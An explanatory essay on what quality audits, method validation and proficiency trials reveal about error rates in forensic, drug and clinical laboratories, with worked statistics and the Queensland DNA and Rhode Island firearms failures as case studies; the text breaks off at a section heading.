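# Can quality-system audits and proficiency trials estimate how often a testing service is wrong?

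## What audits, method validation and proficiency trials each measure

Most people who rely on forensic, medical and drug-testing laboratories cannot check the results. A court, for example, cannot go back and measure the alcohol that was in a driver's blood months earlier, so it looks for evidence that the laboratory is trustworthy. An outside body may have audited the laboratory against a published standard. Chemists will have validated the method by testing it on samples of known composition before it was used. The laboratory may also take part in proficiency trials, in which an organiser periodically sends it test samples and marks its answers. Judges and customers often take good results on all three to mean that the laboratory's results are rarely wrong. The three exercises measure different things, and whether they support that conclusion depends on what each one measures.

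Suppose a laboratory receives a tube of blood drawn from a driver after a traffic stop. The laboratory logs it in, an analyst runs it through an instrument alongside control samples of known strength, and a colleague reviews the data. The laboratory then reports 0.082 grams of ethanol per decilitre, plus or minus 0.004, at a coverage probability of 99.7%. This result is an example from *Informational Scientific Primers for Officers of the Court* (Jones, Farrell and Benson, 2025), a set of short guides for judges and lawyers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the legal limit is 0.08, the reading is over the limit, but the bottom of its range, 0.078, is under it.

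An auditor who pulled this case file could check whether the chain of custody has gaps, the analyst was trained in the method, the pipettes were in calibration, the control sample came out within its limits and the reviewer signed. From this she could judge whether the laboratory followed its own procedure that day, as far as the paperwork shows, but not how much alcohol was in the blood. She may well never open this file, because accreditation bodies, as Jones and colleagues describe them, audit a sample of records. They typically return once a year for a lighter check and must reassess the laboratory at least every five years.

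Chemists validated the method before the driver's blood sample arrived, so their data include nothing about that sample. They repeatedly measured blood with known amounts of ethanol and recorded how widely the readings scattered (precision) and how far the average was from the true value (bias). The margin of plus or minus 0.004 on the driver's report is based largely on this kind of work, and it covers only the error expected when the method is carried out as written. If a clerk at the front desk swapped two labels, the driver's true figure might be 0.02, but the reported margin would be no wider.

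The organiser of a proficiency trial cannot use the driver's tube, because nobody knows its true concentration. Instead, the organiser sends a tube prepared at a chosen concentration. An announced trial measures how well staff perform when they know they are being assessed. If the tube is disguised as an ordinary police submission, it goes through the same front desk and queue as real samples, so a swapped label would also affect the score. Either kind of trial gives the organiser a single result for a tube other than the driver's.

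### Three questions under one word

A quality-system audit checks whether an organisation has, and follows, the procedures that a standard requires. Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition that a laboratory meets such a standard for named tests. For testing laboratories the standard is usually ISO/IEC 17025, which covers laboratory competence. Method validation is evidence, gathered before a method is used, that it works for its purpose under stated conditions. In a proficiency trial (or proficiency test), laboratories or examiners analyse samples for which the organiser already has the answers. Participants in a declared trial know they are being tested, while in a blind trial the samples look like casework, the real samples that customers send in.

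A lawyer who asks whether a laboratory is "reliable" may want to know whether the analyst followed the procedure, whether the procedure can distinguish true from false when properly followed, or how often the results the laboratory issues are wrong.

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, all at NIST, 2024) distinguishes *method conformance*, the analyst's adherence to the procedure, from *method performance*, the method's capacity to separate true from false propositions. The Texas Forensic Science Commission has based a proposal for firearms testimony on the same two terms. A fingerprint examiner may satisfy every criterion in the manual and still declare a false identification, which the paper would class as appropriate because the examiner followed the method. Another examiner may declare a correct identification from a print that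 lacks the minimum detail the manual requires, and that result would be inappropriate. Nobody has data on how often identifications made without the required detail are correct, because the validation data describe a method the examiner was not using.

The frequency of wrong results in casework depends on conformance and performance together, and a little algebra shows how. Suppose analysts follow the procedure in a share *c* of cases and go wrong in a share *e* of those, and that where they depart from it they go wrong in a share *d*. The overall error rate is then

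*c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *d*

Suppose, for illustration, that analysts follow the method in 98% of cases, and that their error rate is 0.5% when they follow it and 20% when they do not. The total error rate is then 0.49% + 0.40%, or 0.89%, nearly double what a validation study would suggest. Validation data help estimate the error rate when analysts follow the method, and an audit gives some idea of how often they follow it, provided that departures show up in the records. Neither measures the error rate when analysts depart from the method. The main advantage of a blind trial is that it measures the total error rate directly.

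ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for measurement uncertainty and the performance characteristics of methods but, as Jones and colleagues point out, does not require laboratories to calculate an error rate. They also remind courts that accreditation does not guarantee any individual result. Critics whose views they report go further, complaining that an accreditation assessment shows only that an organisation does what it says it does. That seems slightly too strong, since a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025 has to validate its methods and an auditor can ask for the data. But the complaint is partly fair, because accreditation standards rely on general phrases such as "fit-for-purpose", and where no published test method gives performance criteria, the laboratory generally decides for itself what counts as good enough.

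### The error rates

For a method with only two possible outputs the arithmetic is short. Sort the results into true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). Then:

- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of truly negative samples that the laboratory reports as positive;
- false-negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of truly positive samples that it reports as negative;
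- false-discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP), the share of reported positives that are wrong.

Jones and colleagues give a worked table with 190 known positives and 190 known negatives. The method misses 4 of the positives, a false-negative rate of 2.1%, and wrongly flags 1 of the negatives, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The false-positive rate does not depend on how many known positives the study included.

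The false-discovery rate is the share of positive results that are wrong, and it is the rate that a juror who has just heard the word "positive" would most like to know. The table below shows invented results for one method, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 4%, in two caseloads of 1,000.

| | Half the cases truly positive | One case in twenty truly positive |
|---|---|---|
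| Truly positive, reported positive | 480 | 48 |
| Truly positive, reported negative | 20 | 2 |
| Truly negative, reported positive | 10 | 19 |
| Truly negative, reported negative | 490 | 931 |
| All reported positives | 490 | 67 |
| False-discovery rate | 2.0% | 28.4% |
| Share of all results that are wrong | 3.0% | 2.1% |

The method is the same in both columns. One reported positive in 49 is wrong where true positives are common, but more than one in four is wrong where they are rare, because the 2% false-positive rate applies to many more negatives. The last row is misleading because the share of all results that are wrong is lower on the caseload where the laboratory's positives deserve far less trust.

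In general, if a share *p* of cases are truly positive,

false-discovery rate = (1 − *p*) × FPR / [(1 − *p*) × FPR + *p* × (1 − FNR)]

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Odds make the same point more compactly. A positive report from this method is 0.96 / 0.02 = 48 times as likely when the sample is truly positive as when it is not, so it multiplies the odds by 48, whatever they were beforehand. Even odds become 48 to 1. Odds of 1 to 19 become 48 to 19, and 19 / 67 is the 28.4% in the table.

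A trial therefore cannot directly give a false-discovery rate for casework. The organiser of a trial chooses how many true positives to include, and Swofford and colleagues object to using rates of this kind to measure a method because they depend on that arbitrary choice. In a courtroom, the odds before the test depend on the rest of the evidence, which is ordinarily not for the laboratory to assess. The rates that might carry over from a trial to casework are the false-positive rate and the false-negative rate.

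### When a trial's error rate carries over

Jonathan Koehler, of Northwestern University's law school, argued in *Fingerprint Error Rates and Proficiency Tests* (2008) for mandatory double-blind tests under disinterested administrators. He rejected the objection that such a programme would be too difficult, expensive or slow. He set out a design for the trials in *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences*, a 2011 working paper that a law journal published under the same title in 2013. In *Forensics or Fauxrensics* (2017), he called the idea "Type II" proficiency testing to distinguish it from the ordinary kind, and wrote that disinterested researchers had still not run appropriate studies in any forensic discipline.

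His most laborious requirement is that the test items approximate a random draw from real cases. Administrators would take a database of, say, five years of cases in some jurisdiction, draw a random sample of those with forensic evidence, and manufacture new evidence that resembles it. One item might have two clear fingerprints, with one suspect and two innocent people to compare, and another a single bad smudge and ten suspects, two of them identical twins. Administrators would rate each item's difficulty on an agreed scale and never use the same materials twice.

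Error rates vary widely with the difficulty of the test items. Koehler and Shiquan Liu studied a mandatory proficiency test, completed by 125 fingerprint agencies, that included two pairs of very similar prints from different people. According to the abstract in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), 17 of 107 responses to one pair were false positives (15.9%), as were 27 of 96 responses to the other (28.1%). Neither figure should be taken as the error rate of fingerprint examination, since most pairs in casework are presumably easier. But a trial with no such pairs would make errors look too rare. Jones and colleagues concede that commercial test items are designed to resemble routine work and may not represent the hardest items that a laboratory receives.

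A proficiency trial's error count also depends on who takes part. Koehler wants a random sample of all forensic scientists who testify, with no opting in or out. The summary report of an ordinary trial covers whoever took part, and without a sampling rule, readers can't tell whether its error count is too high or too low for experienced examiners who testify. It may be too high because participants can include trainees, research staff and people from unaccredited laboratories, or too low if the laboratories that sign up are the conscientious ones.

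Koehler also says the tests should be blind, meaning that nobody with a direct interest in how the examiners perform should know that the materials are a test. This includes a supervisor who might otherwise give the case to her best analyst. He argues that people, including professionals, behave differently when they are observed. The US Defense Department's urine-testing programme was already using blind samples when critics called the idea impracticable, and Houston's crime laboratory has since slipped disguised test cases into several kinds of forensic work.

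The organiser must also know the correct answers. Ground truth is the correct answer, known from how the sample was made. The assigned value is the answer the organiser scores against, and it can differ from ground truth. Jones and colleagues list five ways to set an assigned value, from most to least certain: the known formulation of the item, a certified reference value, other reference values, a consensus of expert participants, and a consensus of all participants. When the organiser uses a consensus of all participants, an error that most laboratories share becomes the assigned value, and a laboratory that reports the correct answer fails.

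A stated scoring rule matters when a method has a third possible output, because the error rate depends on how that output is counted. Fingerprint and firearms examiners may report "inconclusive", a result that neither affirms nor denies that two items share a source. In one example from Jones and colleagues, examiners make 315 same-source comparisons and call 302 of them correctly and 13 inconclusive; of 225 different-source comparisons, they call 215 correctly and 10 inconclusive. Leaving out the inconclusives makes both error rates zero, while counting them as mistakes gives a false-positive rate of 4.4% and a false-negative rate of 4.1%. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, examined one fingerprint study and one bullet study, both of which gave examiners comparisons with known answers and scored only their conclusions.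 The published error rates in both studies had in effect counted every inconclusive as correct.

Swofford and colleagues describe an imaginary method that returns "inconclusive" every time. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both zero, but it is useless. They recommend replacing the pair of error rates with a full table of results, with a row for each true state and a column for each possible conclusion. Their second example shows what the two error rates leave out. Two imaginary methods both have false-positive and false-negative rates of 1%, but the first returns "inconclusive" for 10% of same-source pairs and 40% of different-source pairs, while the second does the reverse. An inconclusive result from the first method is therefore mild evidence that the sources differ, and one from the second is mild evidence that they are the same.

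Even if a trial met all of these conditions, there is some disagreement about what a court could do with the result. Jones and colleagues warn against using pass/fail data from performance monitoring as the error rate for a specific case, for the person testifying or for the discipline. That warning is plainly right for ordinary trials, which fail most of the conditions above. But they also say that an average error rate is seldom correct for any single situation, and this would apply to Koehler's trials too. Koehler accepts this but denies that it matters much. He wants a "first pass" rate, a base rate for the field that a juror can adjust up or down on learning that the print was smudged or the examiner experienced. He compares it to forecasting whether a baseball player will get a hit, where the forecaster starts from the general rate of about one in four and then considers who is pitching.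 It is hard to see an alternative, since a juror without a base rate will adjust from some number anyway, and that number may well be zero.

### How much a clean record proves

The remaining condition is enough independent trials, and here the mathematics gives a definite answer. Many laboratories and examiners can truthfully say that they have never failed a proficiency test. Let the unknown probability of an error on any one trial be *q*, and let the trials be independent. The chance of getting through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For small *q* a clean record is unsurprising, and as *q* grows it becomes harder to believe. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

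(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, and so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3, and ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small, the bound is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a study had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. The exact formula can also be used at other confidence levels, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* counts as its advantage over the rule of three. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01, for 99% confidence, gives a bound of about 4.6/*n*.

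| Trials without an error | Exact 95% upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

The row for 20 is realistic. In Eldridge and Champod's illustrated explainer on fingerprint errors, an examiner says that she has taken yearly proficiency tests for more than 20 years without one erroneous identification, and that an error rate from so few cases would not fairly reflect her performance. She is right, because if each year's test counts as one trial, her record is compatible with any rate of false identification from zero to about one in every seven or eight comparisons. Each test probably contained several comparisons, which would lower the upper bound somewhat, but not to a rate that a court would call negligible.

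Koehler uses the row for 100 to explain why he does not want individual error rates. An examiner who makes 100 comparisons under rigorous conditions without a mistake has an error rate between zero and about 3%. He expects the 3% to cause anger and confusion in court, where people will ask how an examiner who made no mistakes can have an error rate. Getting the upper bound below 1% takes 299 error-free trials, and getting it below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. No working examiner will complete that many, so he pools examiners' results and estimates a rate for the field.

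For a false-positive rate, the *n* in the formula counts only the truly negative samples. If 80 of the 100 comparisons in a trial are true matches, only 20 could produce a false identification, so a perfect score bounds the false-positive rate at 13.9%, not 3%. Having more examiners judge the same samples doesn't increase *n* either. If 100 examiners all judge the same pair of prints, the organiser learns a lot about that pair but rather little about the range of pairs in casework. The fingerprint test that Koehler and Liu studied drew 203 responses on look-alike prints, but they covered only two pairs, and the error rate on one was nearly double the rate on the other.

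## Accredited laboratories that issued wrong results: Queensland and Rhode Island

Before an outside body accredits a laboratory, an assessor checks examiners' proficiency test records, reviews manuals and case files, and watches staff at work, among other things. Queensland's state DNA laboratory and Rhode Island's state crime laboratory were both accredited, but both issued reports that were wrong or misleading, and assessors did not uncover the problem at either laboratory.

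### How an assessment works

The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits forensic laboratories in the United States, and the National Association of Testing Authorities (NATA) accredits them in Australia. Rhode Island PBS's *What Will It Take to Exonerate the Rhode Island State Crime Lab?* (2025) reports that ANAB sent six people to the Rhode Island laboratory for three days in March 2025. They came to assess its policies, examine finished and current cases, and observe examiners in the firearms, trace evidence and fingerprint sections.

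Much of the work is reading documents. Hurley (2019), in *San Diego County Sheriff's Department Regional Crime Laboratory 2018*, gives a clause-by-clause account of an ANAB assessment. It covers the laboratory's calibration of breath-alcohol instruments, not its casework, and uses the 2005 edition of the standard. For each clause Hurley sets out the requirement as a question, the evidence he relied on and a verdict. Here are four of the entries, shortened:

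| Requirement | Evidence recorded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Staff are free from undue commercial, financial and other pressures | Quality manual, organisational chart, job descriptions, records | Conforming |
| The laboratory checks purchased supplies before using them | On-site review, interviews | Conforming |
| Staff have the authorised editions of documents where they need them | Document review, on-site review, Qualtrax system | Conforming |
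| Subcontracted work goes to a competent laboratory | The laboratory does not subcontract calibrations | Not applicable |

The first row is part of a longer clause on organisation. An organisational chart can hardly show whether managers press analysts to work faster, so the verdict means little more than that the laboratory has arrangements to prevent this. The verdicts also depend on the assessor's care. Hurley cites Qualtrax, a document-control program, in the third row, yet marks a later clause not applicable on the grounds that the laboratory does not keep its documents on a computerised system.

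Assessors then take a sample of case files and check, among other things, whether the notes would let another analyst repeat the work and whether the report contains what a reader needs to interpret it. Bolz (2025) points out in *Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory 2025* that the findings rest on whichever records, locations and staff were available during the visit. Assessors usually watch some tests as well. An analyst being watched is in much the same position as a participant in a declared trial, except that she may be working on a real sample whose true answer nobody knows.

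Assessors ask for evidence that each method works. NATA's *Specific Accreditation Criteria* (2019) requires a laboratory that adopts an already validated method to try it on known samples first and keep the records. Laboratories must also assess examiners' competence on material with known ground truth or, where none exists, on the closest approximation, such as material on which several examiners have independently agreed. Once a method is in use, the standard requires the laboratory to monitor the validity of its results. *Rhode Island State Crime Laboratory 2026* (Hughes, 2026) reproduces this clause, which lists eleven possible checks, including control samples and repeat tests. The last is blind samples, which the laboratory need use only "where appropriate".

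Finally, the assessors record each unmet requirement as a nonconformity. The laboratory looks for the cause, works out whether the fault affected any reports, corrects the fault and sends in the evidence. ANAB decides on accreditation only after the laboratory has resolved every nonconformity. Bolz's team collected its data in Rhode Island on 18 March 2025, and on 5 June ANAB (2025) decided to maintain the laboratory's accreditation.

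### Why a count of nonconformities is not an error rate

Bolz lists 15 nonconformities. Rhode Island PBS's *Rhode Island State Crime Lab Passes Accreditation Review* (2025) reports these as 15 of 172 professional standards, or 8.7%, and a reader could easily mistake that percentage for a rate of wrong results.

The 15 in the numerator are unmet requirements, many of which involve no wrong result. For example, some guns in the reference collection had no unique identifier, and the fingerprint section did not keep the labels of used-up reagents. The laboratory's failure to estimate the uncertainty of its firearm length measurements counts twice because it breaches two clauses, but a breach of one clause counts once whether it affects a single report or every report the laboratory has issued.

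The denominator is also unsuitable for an error rate, because it counts requirements, not samples. It would be 172 whether the laboratory handled ten cases a year or ten thousand. The assessors could not have counted the wrong results in the files they sampled, because they did not know the true answers. By June the laboratory had resolved all 15 nonconformities, so an error rate calculated this way would have fallen from 8.7% to zero in eleven weeks.

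Some of the findings give good reason to expect mistakes, but they don't show how many. The firearms procedures were not detailed enough to ensure that examiners worked and reported consistently, and the examiners' notes were too sparse for anyone to repeat the analysis. The fire debris section was reporting inconclusive results under a test method that does not allow them.

### Queensland: an approved procedure with a misleading report

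Queensland's DNA laboratory was part of the state health department. In 2022 the state government set up a commission of inquiry into the laboratory under Walter Sofronoff, a retired appeal court president. The laboratory's own scientists had been raising concerns for years, and a police inspector had been pressing for answers. A podcast had also drawn attention to the 2013 murder of Shandee Blackburn, in which the laboratory had obtained no DNA profile even from samples that almost certainly came from spilled blood. In his *Final Report*, Sofronoff (2022) concluded that these problems would never have emerged without the persistence of a few individuals.

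The clearest failure concerned samples with very little DNA. A laboratory first measures how much DNA an extract contains, then copies the DNA and reads the profile. If the extract is weak, analysts can concentrate it through a filter before copying. barnoldlaw's *Forensics* (2022) reproduces part of Sofronoff's interim report on this practice. Until early 2018, the laboratory automatically concentrated and then profiled major-crime samples that measured between 0.001 and 0.0088 nanograms per microlitre. It then adopted "option 2" from an internal review of the practice and stopped work on such samples after measuring them.

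QLS Proctor's *DNA inquiry interim report* (2022) explains that the laboratory had agreed with the police not to test these samples further because resources were short. Witness statements instead described the samples as containing insufficient DNA for further processing, which a court would naturally take to mean that an expert had judged them unsuitable. Sofronoff found the statements untrue or misleading. He objected, as quoted in Research Career's *Lab change makes legal mess*, that they implied certainty that no usable profile could be obtained, when nobody knew that.

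The interim report suggested that up to 10.6% of the samples could have produced a usable profile. If the laboratory stopped work on 1,000 of them, up to 106 of its statements would have been wrong, and the other 894 or more would have happened to be right. This means that at most 10.6% of the negative reports were wrong. That is not the laboratory's false-negative rate, which would be a share of all samples capable of giving a profile, including the stronger ones that the laboratory did process. The 10.6% also understates the problem with the wording, because all 1,000 statements would have implied a scientific judgment that nobody had made.

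The practice lasted from February 2018 until June 2022. LabOnline's *Qld forensic scientists provided misleading information* (2022) reported that the government would audit the affected major-crime samples. Sofronoff wrote in his final report that the number of cases affected, and whether better testing would have changed their outcomes, could not be quantified. He expected that the main harm was lost evidence for the prosecution, and he found nothing that cast doubt on the matches the laboratory had reported.

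When they applied the threshold, staff were following an approved procedure. An auditor who opened one of these files would have found a measured quantity, a documented cut-off, a decision to stop and the standard wording, all in order. Following the method more closely would not have helped, because the fault was in the procedure and every analyst who followed it correctly repeated the fault. Sofronoff also found mismanagement and dishonesty among senior managers, so this was not purely an honest mistake in a manual.

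An assessor could still have objected under ISO/IEC 17025, which requires laboratories to report results accurately, clearly and unambiguously, with all the information necessary to interpret them. Bolz's team used this clause in Rhode Island against firearms reports that did not state the calibre clearly. To use it in Queensland, an assessor would have had to ask whether the approved sentence was true and know enough about DNA profiling to doubt it. Few people in the laboratory's own chain of command could have done so. Sofronoff found that when the head of the health department asked in June 2022 for a return to the earlier process, nobody above the managing scientist had the expertise to see that her advice was wrong.

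The internal quality system had similar gaps. Its quality manager covered about 350 staff in five scientific areas and had no training in DNA analysis. At the hearings she could not name a quality issue in the DNA laboratory that she had raised proactively in the previous five years. The system missed serious deficiencies in the laboratory's validations, including those of Quant Trio, a kit for measuring DNA, and Proflex, a machine for copying it. Validation records existed, so an assessor who checked only for their presence would have missed these deficiencies too.

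Two outside experts, Heidi Baker and Rebecca Kogios, told the inquiry that the organisation's approach to quality fell within the range of best practice, though they wanted it strengthened. Sofronoff nonetheless called it inadequate. He was judging the approach by the failures it had let through, while the experts were assessing the arrangements themselves.

The inquiry's report also criticised ISO/IEC 17025 as insufficient to assure quality, a criticism Doyle (2024) considers in *QHFSS DNA laboratory*. A defender of the standard can reply that it already requires valid methods and accurate reports, so a laboratory with these faults was not conforming to it. That reply is reasonable, but it makes accreditation look worse, because if so, the laboratory was accredited despite not meeting the standard.

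Sofronoff's recommendations included a quality manager who would deal only with DNA casework and be independent of it. A second inquiry, the DNA Project 13 Inquiry (2023), concerned the laboratory's report verifying an automated method for extracting DNA. The government accepted the recommendations of both inquiries and committed $170 million to forensic services, according to Forensic Science Queensland's *Commissions of inquiry*.

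### Rhode Island: a sound procedure and a wrong identification

In 2021 an examiner at Rhode Island's laboratory compared 13 fired cartridge cases from a murder investigation in Pawtucket with test shots from a Glock pistol that police had seized. He concluded that the pistol had fired all 13, and a second examiner verified the result. By 2024 the first examiner was unable to testify, so the second re-examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion, which a third examiner verified. The three examiners' error was discovered when the cartridge cases were matched to another Glock, held by the Boston police.

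The commission that oversees the laboratory hired a consultant to investigate. In *Report of Findings*, Nichols (2024) describes how the examiners gave too much weight to one mark, the aperture shear, which is a band of fine scratches typical of cartridge cases fired in Glocks. The band contains so many scratches that some will line up by chance, and Nichols saw only such chance agreement. The firing pin impressions were clearly different, and so were the marks from the breech face, the surface against which the base of the cartridge rests.

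Nichols writes that the breech-face marks were so different that they "can be considered" a difference in class characteristics, the features shared by guns of one design. A class difference alone is enough to rule a gun out. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, drop the qualification and call the identification obviously impossible. Nichols's wording seems safer because both pistols were Glocks, but on either account the examiners should have eliminated the seized gun.

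The laboratory was accredited when Nichols reported in October 2024. Its next full assessment was not due until 2027, so it was very probably accredited when the second and third examiners repeated the mistake earlier in 2024. Its status in 2021 is less clear. Nichols judged its policies and procedures sufficient and standard for the field, and noted that it did more proficiency testing than the minimum. Managers told him that the same procedures had caught an earlier misidentification. He blamed the error on a lack of diligence, probably compounded by confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects.

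The laboratory's written procedures included an unusually strong safeguard. A second examiner had to verify every conclusion except eliminations based on class characteristics and, whenever possible, do so without knowing the first examiner's answer. But the worksheet appears to have recorded both examiners' results together. The person who re-examined the case in 2024 had already endorsed the identification in 2021. The third examiner told Nichols that he too had known the answer, because the first examiner had mentioned it in conversation.

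A warning was also missed in April 2022, when a national centre that searches images of cartridge cases for possible links between shootings connected these 13 to the other Glock. Such leads go to investigators, who decide whether to ask a laboratory to confirm them. Nichols thought it understandable that an investigator would not pursue this one, since the laboratory had already named a gun, and that the examiners would have dismissed it as a false lead.

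A later competency test shows how a good score can mislead. An outside consultant gave the first examiner bullets and cartridge cases marked by ten consecutively made barrels and ten consecutively made breech faces, which should be about as similar as those of different guns can be. He made every available identification and no false ones. But the instructions told him that each unknown belonged to one of the known sets, so he could succeed by choosing the closest set. In the Pawtucket case, the right gun was not among the choices. He told Nichols he was confident he would have picked the correct pistol if police had submitted both. Nichols recommended taking him off comparison work despite the pass and, if the laboratory ever reinstated him, retesting him on sets in which some unknowns match nothing.

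Nichols also re-examined 14 other cases and found no further false identifications, though he would have made an identification in one that the laboratory had called inconclusive. This is weak reassurance because the laboratory chose the cases and there were few of them. Even if all 14 had been independent chances to make a false identification, the 95% upper bound on the rate of false identifications would be about 19%. An outside laboratory later flagged a problem with a second gun case from 2021.

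The laboratory suspended its toolmark examinations in August 2024, and laboratories in Connecticut, Massachusetts and New Hampshire retested evidence in nearly two dozen criminal cases. All three examiners left. Two former New York police examiners took over under contract, and the commission required laboratories in Texas and New Hampshire to verify their work, which could take six to eight weeks. When the director asked in May 2025 to send out fewer cases for verification, the commission's chair told him to propose a statistically valid sample first.

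The laboratory also rewrote its firearms manuals and worksheets after the 2025 assessment. The changes addressed one of Nichols's complaints, that the notes often left unclear which items an examiner had compared and which marks he had relied on. An earlier audit could perhaps have found this problem. It is harder to say whether fuller notes would have exposed the false identification, because the examiners believed it was correct. ANAB (2026) maintained the accreditation again in April 2026.

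### Blind and non-blind verification

People tend to overestimate how much protection verification gives because they multiply the error probabilities, which is valid only if the judgments are independent. Nichols reports that published studies of firearms examiners have found false-positive rates of up to 1 or 2%. If each of the four judgments in the Pawtucket case had carried an independent 2% risk, all four would have been wrong about once in six million times. The obvious explanation for the four errors is that the judgments were not independent. Examiners can also make the same error because a comparison is hard, but Nichols thought the differences in this case were clear.

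Let *f* be the first examiner's false-positive rate, and *a* the probability that the verifier endorses a false identification. The share of truly different pairs that end up as verified false identifications is then

*f* × *a*

If *f* is 1%, a verifier who endorses one in ten false identifications lowers the final rate to 0.1%, but a verifier who endorses nine in ten lowers it only to 0.9%.

Scurich and Albright know of only one empirical study of verification in firearms work, a field study by Mattijssen and others (2020) of casework in a European laboratory. The odds that the second examiner would disagree were five times as high when that examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. For instance, if examiners who knew the first conclusion disagreed in 2% of cases, those who did not know it would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had the higher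 professional status, which suggests deference.

The study could not measure *a*, because nobody knew the ground truth in those cases. Some of the extra disagreements may have been the second examiner's mistakes. But agreement that depends so heavily on knowing the first answer is poor evidence that the answer is right. Scurich and Albright conclude that laboratories should verify blind or not at all. But Nichols doubts that a laboratory with so few examiners can keep every verification blind. He suggests having a nearby laboratory verify a random selection of cases blind, which would at least show how often the two laboratories disagree.

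### What accreditation prevents

Many accreditation rules are meant to prevent specific errors. NATA does not allow laboratories to label only the lid of a container, because an analyst handling a batch of similar samples might put the lids back on the wrong ones. DNA laboratories must use separate rooms for examining items, extracting DNA and copying it, and if they take samples from items, they must swab the premises to check that cleaning works. Without these precautions, swapped samples or contamination could put an innocent person's DNA profile in the wrong file, and even a careful examiner at a later stage might never notice.

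Assessors also find gaps in procedure that no one has yet linked to a wrong result. In March 2026 Hughes found that the Rhode Island laboratory had no documented procedure for technical review of cases submitted only for the ballistic image database. The laboratory had not recognised that staff were doing analysis when they sorted these cases. It reinstated the review, rechecked a random selection of earlier cases and found no problems.

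Errors that a rule of this kind prevents go unrecorded, but a failure may lead to a public inquiry. The Queensland and Rhode Island laboratories are in this section because they failed, so they cannot show whether accredited laboratories make fewer mistakes than others. There is little direct evidence on this. A 2023 proficiency test on bullets allows a rough comparison of errors between accreditation groups, but laboratories were not assigned to those groups at random. If accredited laboratories did better, accreditation might have improved them, or better-funded and more careful laboratories might be more likely to seek it.

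## Alcohol, drug and clinical laboratories: declared and blind trials

A blood-alcohol result can be wrong by a little or a lot, unlike a bullet comparison, which is either right or wrong. An organiser who knows how much alcohol is in a test sample can therefore record the size of each laboratory's error, which is more informative than a pass or a fail. Since the 1970s, researchers have also sent some drug laboratories test samples both openly and blind. Comparing the results gives some idea of how far a declared trial overstates a laboratory's accuracy.

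### How a trial scores a measurement

*The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) describes the usual design of a proficiency trial. The international standard ISO/IEC 17043, revised in 2023, sets requirements for the organisations that run trials, and a second standard, ISO 13528, revised in 2022, gives the statistical methods.

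The organiser first prepares a batch of material that resembles routine samples. For blood alcohol, it might add a measured amount of ethanol to alcohol-free blood, mix it and fill a hundred tubes. It must then check that the batch is homogeneous and stable. If the mixing was poor, or ethanol escaped through a loose cap, a laboratory could measure its tube correctly and still get a poor score. Participants use their routine method and report by a deadline. They cannot correct or withdraw a result afterwards, because the trial is meant to test their calculations, checking and reporting as well as their chemistry.

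The organiser also needs an assigned value, *X*. For the spiked blood, it can calculate *X* from the amount of ethanol added. If it used the participants' consensus instead, an error they shared could distort the scores, as in bullet comparisons scored by consensus.

Finally, the organiser chooses *s*, the standard deviation for proficiency assessment, which represents how much scatter is tolerable given what customers use the results for. Thompson and colleagues base *s* on that purpose and not on how much the participants' results happened to vary. They suggest that a relative uncertainty of 10% is probably good enough for many environmental measurements, whereas someone pricing a shipment of scrap that contains gold needs a much smaller one. A laboratory that reports a result *x* gets the score

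*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *s*

If a laboratory's results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of *s*, about 95% of its scores will lie between −2 and 2, and only about 0.3% will be below −3 or above 3. Organisers usually call a score between −2 and 2 satisfactory and expect a laboratory to investigate one below −3 or above 3. Scores in between are questionable, but a good laboratory will get one about once in 20 rounds, so a single one is little cause for concern.

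Suppose, with invented figures, that the assigned value is 0.080 grams of ethanol per decilitre and three laboratories all read too high.

| Result (g/dL) | *z* if *s* is 0.002 | *z* if *s* is 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.083 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.085 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.087 | 3.5 | 1.75 |

With the smaller *s*, the first laboratory's score is satisfactory, the second's is questionable and the third's is unsatisfactory, so the third laboratory has to investigate. With the larger *s*, all three scores are satisfactory, although the blood and the results are the same. The organiser can change the share of unsatisfactory scores by choosing a different *s*, so that share is not an error rate.

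A laboratory can also get a satisfactory score and still be wrong about whether a driver was over the limit. The first laboratory read 0.003 too high. The same error on blood from a driver whose true level was 0.078 would give a reading of 0.081, which is over a limit of 0.08. How often this happens depends on how close drivers are to the limit. If a laboratory has no bias and its results scatter with a standard deviation of 0.002, a driver at 0.078 has a 16% chance of a reading of 0.080 or more. For a driver at 0.070, the chance is less than one in a million. A laboratory therefore has no single false-positive rate for "over the limit", but anyone who knows its bias and scatter can calculate the chance of a reading on the wrong side of the limit at any true level.

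Bias greatly affects this calculation, and *z*-scores are slow to reveal it. If the same laboratory's results also run 0.002 too high on average, the driver at 0.078 has a 50% chance of a reading at or over the limit. With *s* set at 0.002, this laboratory would score beyond 2 in about one round in six, and beyond 3 in only one round in 44. Thompson and colleagues expect organisers to run between two and ten rounds a year. At six a year, the laboratory would get a score that required investigation about once in seven years. A quality manager who looked at the scores together would notice much sooner that most were positive.

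### From trial scores to a margin of error

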